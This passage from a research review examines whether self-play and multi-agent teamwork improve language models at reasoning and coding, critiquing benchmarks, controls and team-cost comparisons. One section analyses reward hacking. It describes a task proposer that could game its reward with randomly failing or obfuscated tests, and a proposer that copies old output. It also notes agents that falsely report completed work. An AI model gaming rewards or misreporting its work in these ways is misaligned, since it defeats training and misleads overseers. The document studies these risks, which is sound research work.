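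Some of Stratagem's gains also rest on very few questions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, doubled from 10% to 20%, but on a 30-question test that means six correct answers instead of three. Because GPT-4 graded the reasoning, Stratagem's lead over SPIRAL shows what a stronger model's feedback can add, rather than what competition adds.

### Putting a game-trained model into a team

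Language models might learn to work together by playing games, if people do, but a test in which a model answers exam questions alone would not measure this. Of these projects, only MARSHAL tested its model in multi-agent systems. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, in which two players share a score and must interpret each other's hints. They then used the model in two existing systems without further training. In MAD, copies of the model argue for and against an answer and a judge decides. In AutoGen, they solve a problem together in conversation. The tasks were still exam questions, from seven benchmarks in mathematics and general knowledge.

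| Training | Alone | Debate (MAD) | Cooperation (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on games | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| SPIRAL | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| MARSHAL, competitive games only | not reported | 75.24 | 80.34 |
| MARSHAL, all three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Scores shouldn't be compared across columns, because the solo and team tests used different scoring programs. MARSHAL's full training added 2.1 points in the solo tests, 3.5 in debate and 3.0 in cooperation. SPIRAL scored higher than MARSHAL in the solo tests but lower in both team tests. If MARSHAL had improved only the model's general reasoning, we would expect its advantage over SPIRAL to appear in the solo tests too. Leaving Hanabi out of the training lowered the score by 1.8 points in AutoGen but only 0.7 in debate, which also suggests that the model learned something about cooperation.

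Other results make this less clear. A model trained only on Hanabi scored 81.54 in AutoGen, but so did one trained only on Kuhn poker, which involves no cooperation. The largest gain, 10 points on AIME in AutoGen, again amounts to three questions. No team included a model trained for the same time on non-game problems, so better reasoning could still explain part of the gain in teams.

Yuan and colleagues also looked at how the debates failed on GPQA-Diamond. After game training, the share of failures involving problems such as ignoring another agent's input fell by 11.5%. In AutoGen, one model inferred that its partner might be unsure because the partner had given an answer without ending the conversation. In a debate, a model assigned to the negative side planned to find a different answer and convince the judge, which Yuan and colleagues count as understanding its role. This behavior could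 help when the first answer is wrong, but in a project team it could also mean arguing against a correct decision.

### Competition, or any good practice in reasoning

These results could have two explanations. Playing against an improving opponent may teach a model to consider several possibilities and plan ahead in general, because it has to do so to play well. Alternatively, any practice may work if the model works through suitable problems in writing and learns from good solutions or from whether it succeeded. Games would then be a convenient source of practice, since nobody has to write the answers, but competition would have no special benefit.

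The second reading explains more of the evidence. It accounts for the success of non-game distillation and the large gains in base models. It also fits the small effect of self-play, mostly between 0.3 and 3 points, on models that had already learned to reason or follow instructions. Games had a small lead over non-game material in three of GameSmith's four models, but this isn't evidence against the second reading, because those models were imitating a teacher, not competing. The second reading doesn't explain SPIRAL's advantage over training with fixed opponents, or MARSHAL's larger gains in teams, as well.

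A matched control for the self-play stage would help decide between the interpretations. Two copies of the same distilled model would receive equal amounts of reinforcement learning, one from games against itself and the other from logic or mathematics problems with known answers. None of the main comparisons in these four papers includes such a control. The experiment would be feasible because developers already use problems with checkable answers for reinforcement learning, although Li and colleagues write that annotated data has no further use at the self-play stage.

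### What the exams leave out

Nearly all the tests in these papers consist of short questions with one correct answer. In GameSmith's tests, a model had 8,192 tokens, or several thousand words, to reason and respond. It did not have to choose which problem to work on, ask a user what they wanted or return to its own work a month later. Even MARSHAL's teams worked on one exam question at a time, and their members were copies of the same model. Yuan and colleagues suggest training next on simulated software engineering and collaborative research.

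The averages can also hide how little some tests resemble real work. Six of GameSmith's 13 benchmarks are puzzles from one collection, such as keeping track of objects that people swap, and two of these differ only in whether there are three objects or five. Each of the six counts as much towards the average as 1,000 questions on academic subjects. A company might care about deduction and keeping track of changes, but a higher score on the object-swapping puzzles is weak evidence that a model can keep track of changes in a large software project.

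Feng and colleagues tested models on HumanEval, in which a model reads a description of a short function and writes the code. This is the closest these papers come to testing software work. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 67.9% before training, 77.4% after SPIRAL and 77.9% after Stratagem. There was no control model trained on tasks other than games, and a base model may lose points because it fails to return code in the required form. When Feng and colleagues repeated the test with a version that already followed instructions, it scored 81.1% after SPIRAL and 81.4% after Stratagem. They list no score for that version before game training, so the results don't show whether the games helped it write code.

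## Running the training method on software itself

Under the method claim, a developer who wants better coding agents can skip games and have a model learn by solving programming tasks it sets itself. Something still has to replace a game's rules and score, and two training recipes from 2025 do this by running the code.

### A model that sets itself programming puzzles

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model both to propose tasks and to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and the program's output. In the first kind of task, the model gets the program and the input and has to predict the output. In the second, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. In the third, it gets a few input-output pairs and a short message, and has to write a program that also works on hidden examples.

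The model proposes most tasks by looking at a few of its earlier ones and writing a different program with an input. The method runs each program in Python and rejects any that crash, use packages that could harm the system, or give different outputs on two runs. The output of each remaining program is the correct answer, so nobody has to write one. The model then tries to solve the task several times, getting a reward of 1 for each right answer and a penalty for each wrong one. It also gets a reward for proposing the task, equal to 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all or none do. The process began with one program that returned its input.

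The table gives average scores in per cent on three coding benchmarks and six in mathematics.

| Starting model | Code before | Code after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

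All the training tasks were about code. The models gained 3 to 5 points in code, but most gained far more in mathematics. As with the models trained on games, some of the mathematics gain may come from better use of abilities the models already had.

Zhao and colleagues compare these results with published models that learned from problems people had collected. Their 7B coder model averaged 50.4 across both subjects, ahead of the previous best of 48.6. But that earlier model started from the general Qwen2.5-7B, and *Absolute Zero* reached only 46.8 from the same start. On Llama, training on collected mathematics problems also added more than self-play did (4.5 points against 3.2). Among models that started from the 7B coder, *Absolute Zero* scored 50.4 and the next best scored 44.3. The models also differed in how they were trained, so none of these comparisons is a matched control.

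### Planting and repairing bugs in real projects

*Absolute Zero*'s programs are short and self-contained, so they represent software projects poorly. The bug-planting method of Wei and colleagues uses real projects and has to check much more before it accepts a task. The proposer submits the bug, a script that runs the tests, a list of the test files, a program that reads the results, and a change to the tests that hides the bug.

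The tests must pass on the original code. The bug must change a minimum number of files and break a minimum number of tests, and the weakened tests must hide some of the damage. The method also restores the damaged files one at a time. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, the method rejects the whole task, which stops the proposer from padding a simple bug with irrelevant changes.

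The method also guards against cheating by deleting the project's history, where the solver could look up the original code, and by restoring the original tests before scoring a repair. A failed repair can become a new bug for another attempt, which gives the solver practice on the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

The solver gets +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The proposer gets −1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs, and 1 − 1.8s for any other valid bug, where s is the fraction of the solver's attempts that repair it. With eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs once, but only 0.1 for one that it repairs four times.

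The comparison is better than the one in *Absolute Zero*. The control started from the same 32-billion-parameter model and trained with the same settings on the same projects, but it received bug reports and tests that people had written or selected. Self-play raised the score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, and it stayed ahead of the control throughout training. The lead is more impressive because the benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, and only the control had practised on such descriptions. A small lead could be due to chance, though, because Wei and colleagues estimate a standard error of about 2 points for comparisons on SWE-bench Verified.

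### What the changing opponent adds

Wei and colleagues also tested whether co-adaptation helped, since outperforming training on human-written bug reports doesn't show that it did. They trained a control on a fixed set of valid, solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs, and it did worse than self-play after the same number of training steps. This is direct evidence for the method claim in bug repair.

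One weakness is that the self-play model also practised planting bugs. To plant one, it had to learn how a project's tests work and which parts of the code depend on each other, and this could make it better at repairs even if the bugs it repaired never changed. Practising only planting made the model worse, but planting might still help when combined with repairs. A stricter control would let the model plant bugs for practice but have it repair only bugs from a fixed set.

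Another of their experiments suggests that the opponent matters less. The results were almost as good when they rewarded the proposer for any valid bug, whether or not the solver could repair it. Bug repair therefore hardly depended on opposed rewards, which had driven the sequence of strategies in hide-and-seek. *Absolute Zero* reports a similar result. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only as a solver, and not as a proposer, its average score fell by just 1.4 points, to 45.4.

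The variety of the tasks seems to matter more, and people supplied some of that variety. When Wei and colleagues only asked for bugs, the model mostly changed single lines, and training on these bugs gave the worst results. Results improved when the model was told to remove large pieces of code, and were best when it could also undo changes from the project's history. In *Absolute Zero*, the score fell 3 points when the proposer was no longer shown its earlier tasks, twice the drop from not training it. So the method works on software, but mainly as a source of varied practice that a computer can mark, and it has less to do with rivalry than the term "self-play" suggests.

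### How a proposer can succeed while the solver learns nothing

A proposer doesn't need to set good tasks if it can find an easier way to earn its reward. Zhao and colleagues tried to make tasks harder by asking the model for new programs built out of earlier ones. They dropped the idea because the model often returned the earlier program's output unchanged, which met the requirement without adding difficulty.

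Proposers can also drift towards harder tasks. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, took 800 questions from different stages of *Absolute Zero* training and found that the later ones were harder. They also changed the proposer's reward so that it was highest for tasks the solver got right half the time. This lowered accuracy by 2%, so aiming for that level of difficulty is not an obvious fix.

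Wei and colleagues describe a more serious problem in theory. If the solver repairs a bug with probability p on each of eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward for a valid bug is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

This is highest when p is about 0.26 (they put it at around 0.2). A proposer could therefore earn the highest possible expected reward by writing a test that passes at random 26% of the time, whatever the solver does, and the solver would have nothing to learn. Requiring the test to give the same result every time doesn't help, because the proposer can calculate a seemingly random result from the text of the solver's code. If the tests are fixed, the proposer can put the random failure into the program itself and scramble the code so thoroughly that nobody can find it.

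They haven't seen a model do this, and they think even a very capable one might not if it didn't understand its own situation. A less exotic strategy is to chain ordinary tasks together. If the solver gets each task right 80% of the time, it completes a chain of six 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Once it improves to 90% per task, a chain of 13 brings its success rate back to about 25%. The proposer can keep lengthening the chain indefinitely without setting a new kind of task.

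For this reason, Wei and colleagues advise against letting the proposer fully optimise its reward. They want it to stay close to its original instructions and base its tasks on many real projects. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's ordinary language without continued exposure to human writing, since two copies that only have to understand each other could drift into a private shorthand. In Go, by contrast, more self-play should bring a player closer to the best possible strategy. Anyone who cites AlphaZero to predict unlimited progress in software has to account for this difference.

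### Whether self-play can exceed the base model

Chae and colleagues also compared 3B and 7B *Absolute Zero* models with their base models, counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right. The self-play models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models caught up and moved ahead as k grew, though their lead was not statistically significant.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and training changes these figures to 60% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 30%. But the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate on a single attempt. With 200 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 98% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

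Chae and colleagues explain their result with the general argument that reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers the model already produces. An answer with zero probability never appears, so it never earns a reward, and its probability stays at zero. They conclude that self-play "remains bounded by the reasoning capacity of the base model".

Taken literally, this limit rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, however small, and so could in principle write any text. A Go program that moves at random could also play a perfect game. AlphaZero started from random play and became superhuman without breaking this limit.

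The argument is stronger if it concerns answers that are too unlikely to turn up during training. Even then, a model may reach them gradually. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier tasks that use the same steps raises each one to 90%, the model will succeed on 35% of attempts. Self-play can do this only if the proposer sets those easier tasks.

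The experiment doesn't show that this happened, but it can't rule it out. A few problems that only the trained model solves may not show up in average scores. Chae and colleagues also tested only small models, and not the 14B model that had the largest total gain in *Absolute Zero*. Their result is reasonable evidence that self-play mostly made small models give good answers more often. It doesn't show how much larger models could gain, or how much longer training on real projects could add, since those projects contain information that the base model may never have seen.

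How much the limit matters in practice depends on whether tests can check the code. A programmer with a complete set of tests could run the base model 200 times and keep a version that passes. Without such tests, someone has to read every version, so a model that is usually right the first time is much more valuable.

### Programs that compete in an arena

Both recipes need a computer to decide whether an answer is right. Researchers have tried to loosen this requirement by taking a majority vote among a model's own answers. The 2026 *Stratagem* experiments instead used a language model to judge the reasoning, although the game still decided who won. Another option is a contest between programs, which can show which program is better without anyone knowing the best solution.

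In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had eight language models write programs for six such contests, including poker, tank combat and a game in which snakes try to survive on a grid. Each tournament matched two models over 15 rounds. In every round, each model had up to 30 turns to edit its code, and then the two programs played each other. The models received the match records but kept no memory of earlier rounds beyond what they had written into their project. Their parameters never changed, so the experiment tests whether competition improves the code but not whether it trains the model.

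The 25,200 rounds showed little sign of an arms race. When the same model met the same opponent in separate tournaments, its programs became less alike from round to round, so the models were at least trying different things. But they rarely recovered from a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model overall, won 71% of its rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. After five losses in a row, it won fewer than 15%. Part of this drop is expected, because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. A fairer comparison would use results from the same pair of models before and after a loss.

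Letting the models read each other's code didn't help much either. In a variant of one contest, GPT-5 opened its opponent's code in 12.8% of rounds and its share of wins rose by 7.8 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in almost every round and its share fell slightly. Yang, Lieret and colleagues found that models often invented reasons for their defeats and changed their code without testing whether the changes improved it. The projects also became messier and more repetitive over time. The arena doesn't penalise this, but it makes code harder to maintain.

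Counter-strategies did appear in much smaller games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play the prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game. Each program could read its opponent's code before choosing its moves, and the models could rewrite their programs ten times. The models added countermeasures and tried to exploit their opponents. Only models instructed to deceive used feints, so the feints were not emergent in the sense used here, and deception didn't give those models a substantial advantage. The programs controlled only a few simple moves, so an opponent's plan was much easier to recognise than it would be in a large project.

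In *CodeClash*, the best model didn't win a single round against a program written by a human expert. No model reached the top of either of two ladders of human-written programs, where it had to beat each opponent before facing the next.

### Human opponents a year later

By October 2026, newer models were doing much better. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models using 12 games from an annual programming contest at Tsinghua University and 1,920 programs from past contests. A model could play 128 test matches against opponents it chose and measure its program against the entire field 16 times. Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in six of the games, and none of the models came first in the other six.

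The games differ from those in *CodeClash*, so the two studies don't measure progress on the same scale. The human programs were also fixed, while the models could study them and try again. In capture the flag, the same advantage let two professional testers consistently beat a fixed pair of agents on a single map, though not on maps that changed every game. First place therefore shows that a model can find a strategy that beats the existing field, but not that it would stay ahead if the human contestants could respond, or that an arms race would follow.

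More practice didn't remove the difficulty. The researchers gave one model, GLM-5.3, three times as many matches in four of the games where it had done poorly. It made no progress in two, and in the other two it rose from 26th to 19th place and from 9th to 6th. Models did worse in games with longer rules, coming first in five of the six games with the shortest rules but in only one of the six with the longest.

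The choice of opponents also affected the results. In the three games in which Yang, Liu and colleagues tested this, GLM-5.3 did worst when it practised only against the four strongest programs. It did better when it chose its own opponents, and in two games it did best when it started with mid-ranked opponents and worked up. In one game where it had stopped improving, it reached 15th place instead of 26th by studying other players' matches rather than its own. This suggests that a model that learns only from its own play can miss strategies that other players already use.

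In a game about mining and recruiting heroes, GLM-5.3 rose from 41st place to second after it spread its miners over more mines and then concentrated its upgrades on two heroes. It also tried a larger team and a more aggressive use of one ability, which dropped it to 46th and 43rd. After each drop it went back to its best version, and the study scored every model by its best version rather than its last. This works because the full ranking shows which version is better. A team that maintains software for years may not find out for months that a change was a mistake, and by then it will have built other things on that change.

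## Looking for the same group behaviour in teams of coding agents

Software is a convenient place to test the dynamics claim, because agents that share a project leave a record of every message and edit. That record could contain evidence of four behaviours. Agents may divide the work without anyone assigning it, specialise in the kinds of job they have done before, and find and fix one another's mistakes. A team may also adapt, working together differently after a month than on the first day.

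Any of these behaviours can also come from the designers. If a prompt tells one agent to write code and another to review it, the reviewing isn't emergent, just as flag-carrying wasn't emergent in capture the flag, where the game awarded points for it. The dynamics claim needs evidence of behaviour that the instructions left open and that the agents arrived at by responding to one another. A high score isn't enough, since a team with assigned roles can get one too.

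### Pairs of agents on one project

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to each add a different feature to the same software project. The two features could coexist, but in 77.3% of the 652 tasks the reference solutions changed the code in conflicting ways. Each agent saw only its own feature and worked in its own copy of the project, but could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they also gave both features to a single agent.

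Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair had twice as many available as a single agent, yet did worse. Separate workspaces may explain part of the loss, because the agents couldn't see each other's unfinished code, whereas human programmers usually can. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may cooperate better.

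In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added another feature, some of this drop would happen even if coordination got no harder, because every feature has to pass. If features succeed independently and at the same rate, the two-agent result implies that each passes about 83% of the time, so four would all pass about 47% of the time. The measured 30.0% is well below that, so coordination probably got harder too.

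The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others. One pair agreed exactly which lines each agent would edit but never discussed which values their code should use. Their changes merged cleanly, then failed because the values did not match.

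In some successful runs, the agents did organise themselves without being prompted to. They agreed who would handle which part, reserved blocks of lines for each other, or settled a disagreement by proposing complete alternatives. This is evidence of division of labour through interaction, but it is limited because the designers had already given each agent a feature, and Khatua and colleagues call these patterns rare without saying how often they occurred. The patterns' appearance in successful runs also does not show that they caused the success, since an easier task may leave agents more room both to coordinate and to write correct code.

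### Which tasks gain from more agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without checking them. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with one another. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that hands out subtasks and checks the results. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its agents also discuss the task. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team type. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

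| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | about 21 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | about 56 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | 51.1 | 44.4 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | 17.0 |

Financial analysis gained most because its parts can be done separately. One agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. Crafting an object, by contrast, takes a short sequence of steps, each of which depends on the one before. In one example, a team used one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the object, although only the third step needed an agent.

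Every kind of team had small losses on software repair. But each combination of model and team had only 20 repair tasks, so the results are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The better teams' losses of one to three points are therefore hard to distinguish from no effect.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, because the team has less room to improve. But chance can produce the same pattern, since a single agent that was lucky on 20 tasks will have a high score and make its team look worse. The office tasks also don't fit the rule, because a single agent succeeded on 62.9% of them and the best team still did slightly better.

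Coordination also takes up more of the work as a team grows. If T is the number of turns a team takes and n the number of agents, Kim and colleagues' data roughly follow

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

This gives about 36 turns for four agents and 109 for eight, so doubling the team roughly triples the turns. The figure for eight is an extrapolation, but it shows why a team with a fixed number of tokens can run out of tokens for reasoning.

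The researchers fixed each team's structure in advance, so their results are about which arrangements work, not which ones agents would choose. The results also don't settle whether larger groups would specialise spontaneously.

### What a team has to beat

A team usually uses more tokens than one agent, so a better result may simply come from the extra tokens. Suppose a company has 100 bugs to fix. A single agent uses a million tokens on each and fixes 40 of them. A team of three uses three million tokens on each and fixes 56, which looks like a gain of 16 from teamwork.

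Now give the single agent the same three million tokens, as three separate attempts at each bug. Suppose 40 of the bugs are easy, with an 85% chance of success on each attempt, and 60 are hard, with a 10% chance. One attempt fixes 34 + 6 = 40 bugs on average. Three attempts fix

40 × (1 − 0.15³) + 60 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 39.9 + 16.3 = 56.2,

so the team's gain has disappeared. This assumes that the company has tests that can pick out a successful attempt. If it has to choose among the three blindly, the single agent is back to 40. It could still spend the extra tokens on checking its own work, and that would then be the fair comparison. In a benchmark, the agent must also choose without seeing the hidden tests that decide its score.

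Kim and colleagues tried to control for this by giving all their systems the same token budget, but their figures are inconsistent with equal token use. They report almost the same success rate for a single agent (46.6%) and the hybrid team (45.2%), but 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the agent and 13.6 for the team. If the teams used more tokens, their losses are more damaging and their gains in financial analysis less impressive.

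*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) reports gains for teams on two longer coding benchmarks, PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce a research paper, and Commit0, where they fill in a Python library until it passes its tests. A manager agent works out which parts of the task depend on which, then assigns them to two or four engineer agents. Each engineer works in its own copy of the project, tests its changes and merges them into the main version.

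| Test | Model | One agent | Team | Team's cost relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 times |
| PaperBench | MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 2.4 times |
| PaperBench | GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 1.7 times |
| Commit0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 4.3 times |
| Commit0 | MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 2.8 times |
| Commit0 | GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 2.9 times |

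The gains of 25.6 and 14.7 points in the abstract both come from MiniMax 2.5, the model with the lowest score on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about six points on each test. Its team also took longer than one agent, needing 1,583 seconds on Commit0 instead of 693.

Geng and Neubig argue that extra computation doesn't explain the teams' gains, because doubling a single agent's limit from 100 to 200 steps made little difference. But under the 100-step limit, the single Claude agent stopped after an average of 67 steps on PaperBench and 85 on Commit0, so raising the limit would make little difference anyway. Teams of Claude agents used 168 and 313 steps. On Commit0, where agents can run the tests, a stronger control would let one agent make several attempts and keep the best.

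Repeated attempts could matter a lot here. In one Commit0 project, two runs of the same kind of team passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests, while a single agent passed 17.4%. In the better run, the manager assigned an engineer to a file that many other parts depended on, but nobody worked on that file in the worse run.

Some measures of efficiency don't show how many tokens a team uses in total. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, although the total kept rising as the team grew. For example, if four agents use 100,000 tokens each and eight use 80,000 each, tokens per agent fall while the total rises from 400,000 to 640,000.

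Rearranging a team can also change how many tokens it uses without changing how many bugs it fixes. In *OpenDraco*, Ye Pan, De Martino and Martinez (2026) ran several arrangements with the same small model. Two of them each fixed two of 23 real bugs, but one used 47% fewer tokens than the other. A third had fixed all five of the researchers' invented bugs with the fewest tokens of any arrangement, but it fixed none of the real ones. These were mostly single runs with no single-agent comparison, but they give a reason not to choose a team by its performance on toy problems.

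### Roles found by automated search

A language model can write the roles for a team of agents. In *BOAD* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Claude 4 proposed specialists, such as one that finds the faulty part of the code. In each round, a search program chose three candidates, and an orchestrator used them to work on 12 software issues. Claude 4 then judged whether each specialist had helped. After 20 rounds, the researchers kept the two most helpful.

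The program chose the candidates with the highest values of

m + √(2 ln t / n),

where m is a candidate's average helpfulness so far, t is the round and n is how often the program has tried it. In round 20, the second term is 1.73 for a candidate tried twice and 0.58 for one tried 18 times, so a neglected candidate gets another chance.

On SWE-bench-Live, a collection of 300 recent software issues, a single agent fixed 12.3%, a team with roles written by people fixed 14.0%, and the team found by search fixed 20.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, the handwritten roles lowered the score from 49.8% to 47.4%, while the team found by search reached 53.2%. People's ideas about how to divide programming work may therefore be a poor guide to dividing it among language models.

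However, optimising the single agent's prompt alone achieved about half the searched team's gain on SWE-bench-Live, raising the score to 16.3%. Orchestrators with one, three or four specialists scored between 16.3% and 16.7%, and those with five scored 13.7%. The evidence for specialists therefore comes from the team with two, which fixed 11 more of the 300 issues than the single agent with the optimised prompt.

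The objection that teams use too many tokens applies less to the searched team than to most. That team used about as many tokens as the original single agent on SWE-bench Verified and 24% fewer on SWE-bench-Live, partly because each specialist received only the information it needed. These figures don't include the tokens used in the search.

The search resembles the evolution of rewards in capture the flag, except that the agents there were also learning to play with one another. The coding specialists didn't change after Claude had written and refined their instructions. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that specialised roles are useful in software, but they don't show that a group of coding agents would develop those roles by working together.

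### Whether agents repair one another's mistakes

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in wrong answers. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks overall and independent teams failed on 63.0%, or 1.18 times as many. Once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance.

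Teams with an orchestrator or discussion made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. Agents can therefore catch one another's mistakes, but the designers had built the checking into these teams. When a design doesn't include such a check, agents don't always check each other's work. In some of the searched team's failures, a specialist misunderstood an issue or missed part of the faulty code, and the orchestrator accepted its report as correct.

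Khatua and colleagues saw a similar problem between agents of equal rank. In one run, an agent promised to add a check to the code and later reported that it had done so. Its partner relied on that report, but the check was missing from the merged program. The researchers read 50 failed runs closely and attributed 32% of them to broken commitments of this kind. In another 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner wouldn't carry it out. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as unanswered questions.

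In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven existing systems and sorted the systems' failures into 14 types, such as ignoring another agent's input or disobeying the task specification. The types fall into three groups, covering the system's design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. In the published version, the researchers derived the types from a close reading of 150 records, on which the annotators agreed well (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers then applied the types to more than 1,600 records.

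This classification helps diagnose a team's failures, but it doesn't show how much teamwork contributes to them, since a single agent can also disobey its instructions. To find out, researchers would have to classify failures by single agents on the same tasks and look for types that are more common in teams.

The agents in the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied shared a workspace. Teams that cross company boundaries can fail in further ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep private information and act for different people. Some of its failure types, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability, have no counterpart in the earlier list. Teammates in hide-and-seek all had the same abilities and reward, so that game can't show how agents would solve this problem.

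### A compiler written by sixteen agents

These tests mostly last minutes or hours, which leaves little time for a team to adapt. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much longer project from February 2026. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

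The agents had no orchestrator and didn't message one another. Each agent chose a task, claimed it by adding a small file to the shared project, did the work, merged its changes and started again in a fresh session. If two agents claimed the same task, the system forced the second to choose another. The agents usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem.

The agents therefore divided up the tasks, helped by a rule against duplication. This worked while the project had hundreds of separate failing tests, but not when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was in effect one enormous test. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. They were free to divide the work but didn't, which counts against the dynamics claim.

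Carlini solved the problem by changing the test to compile most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new compiler, so that different agents encountered different bugs. He also assigned the specialist roles. One agent removed duplicated code, another made the compiler faster, and others worked on the speed of the compiled programs, the design and the documentation.

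Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks. The agents kept notes on progress and failed approaches, which could in principle let a team adapt over time. But he doesn't report any change in how they worked together that he hadn't introduced himself.

The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it generates runs slower than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations turned off. The compiler specialist Chris Lattner reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner also concluded that design and stewardship matter more as AI takes over implementation.

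Carlini doesn't compare the team with one agent given the same $20,000, so we can't tell from the project whether 16 agents wrote a better compiler than one would have. The clearest benefit was probably speed, since one agent working at the same pace would have needed about 32 weeks to get through as many sessions. The model also mattered. The previous version, Opus 4.5, had written a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

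### Teams that have not trained together

The hide-and-seek agents trained together, but the coding teams used existing models with fixed parameters. When an agent broke a promise, the team failed the task, but that failure did not make either agent less likely to break another promise. Most of these teams also had no opponent, though *CodeClash* found little sign of an arms race even when agents competed.

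Khatua and colleagues suggest that the models' existing training may even make it harder for them to work together. Developers train models to distrust claims they can't verify, because users may try to mislead them. But an agent that can't see its partner's code has to rely on such claims. Khatua and colleagues haven't tested this hypothesis by changing the training.

The lack of joint training may be only part of the explanation. In hide-and-seek, larger teams locked fewer boxes per hider even though they had trained together. Copies of one model also start with the same skills, so there is little reason for any of them to take a particular role. A human programmer who has worked on a module for a year is the obvious person to fix it, but an agent that starts afresh after every task gains no such advantage unless its notes preserve what it learned.

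Training coding agents as a team would help separate these explanations. As future work, Khatua and colleagues propose rewarding pairs for succeeding together on tasks like theirs, and Geng and Neubig suggest using reinforcement learning to teach the manager to delegate. The nearest result so far is in *MARSHAL*, where game training improved a model's work in teams, but only on exam questions.

The reward for training pairs would be easy to calculate, because tests can show whether both features work. The agents might still learn conventions that only their training partners understand, as self-play agents did in Overcooked. If jointly trained pairs began to divide their work without instructions, while pairs with the same amount of individual training didn't, that would be good evidence that joint training was what the agents had lacked. It wouldn't justify expecting the same of a team that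 a company assembles from separately trained models.

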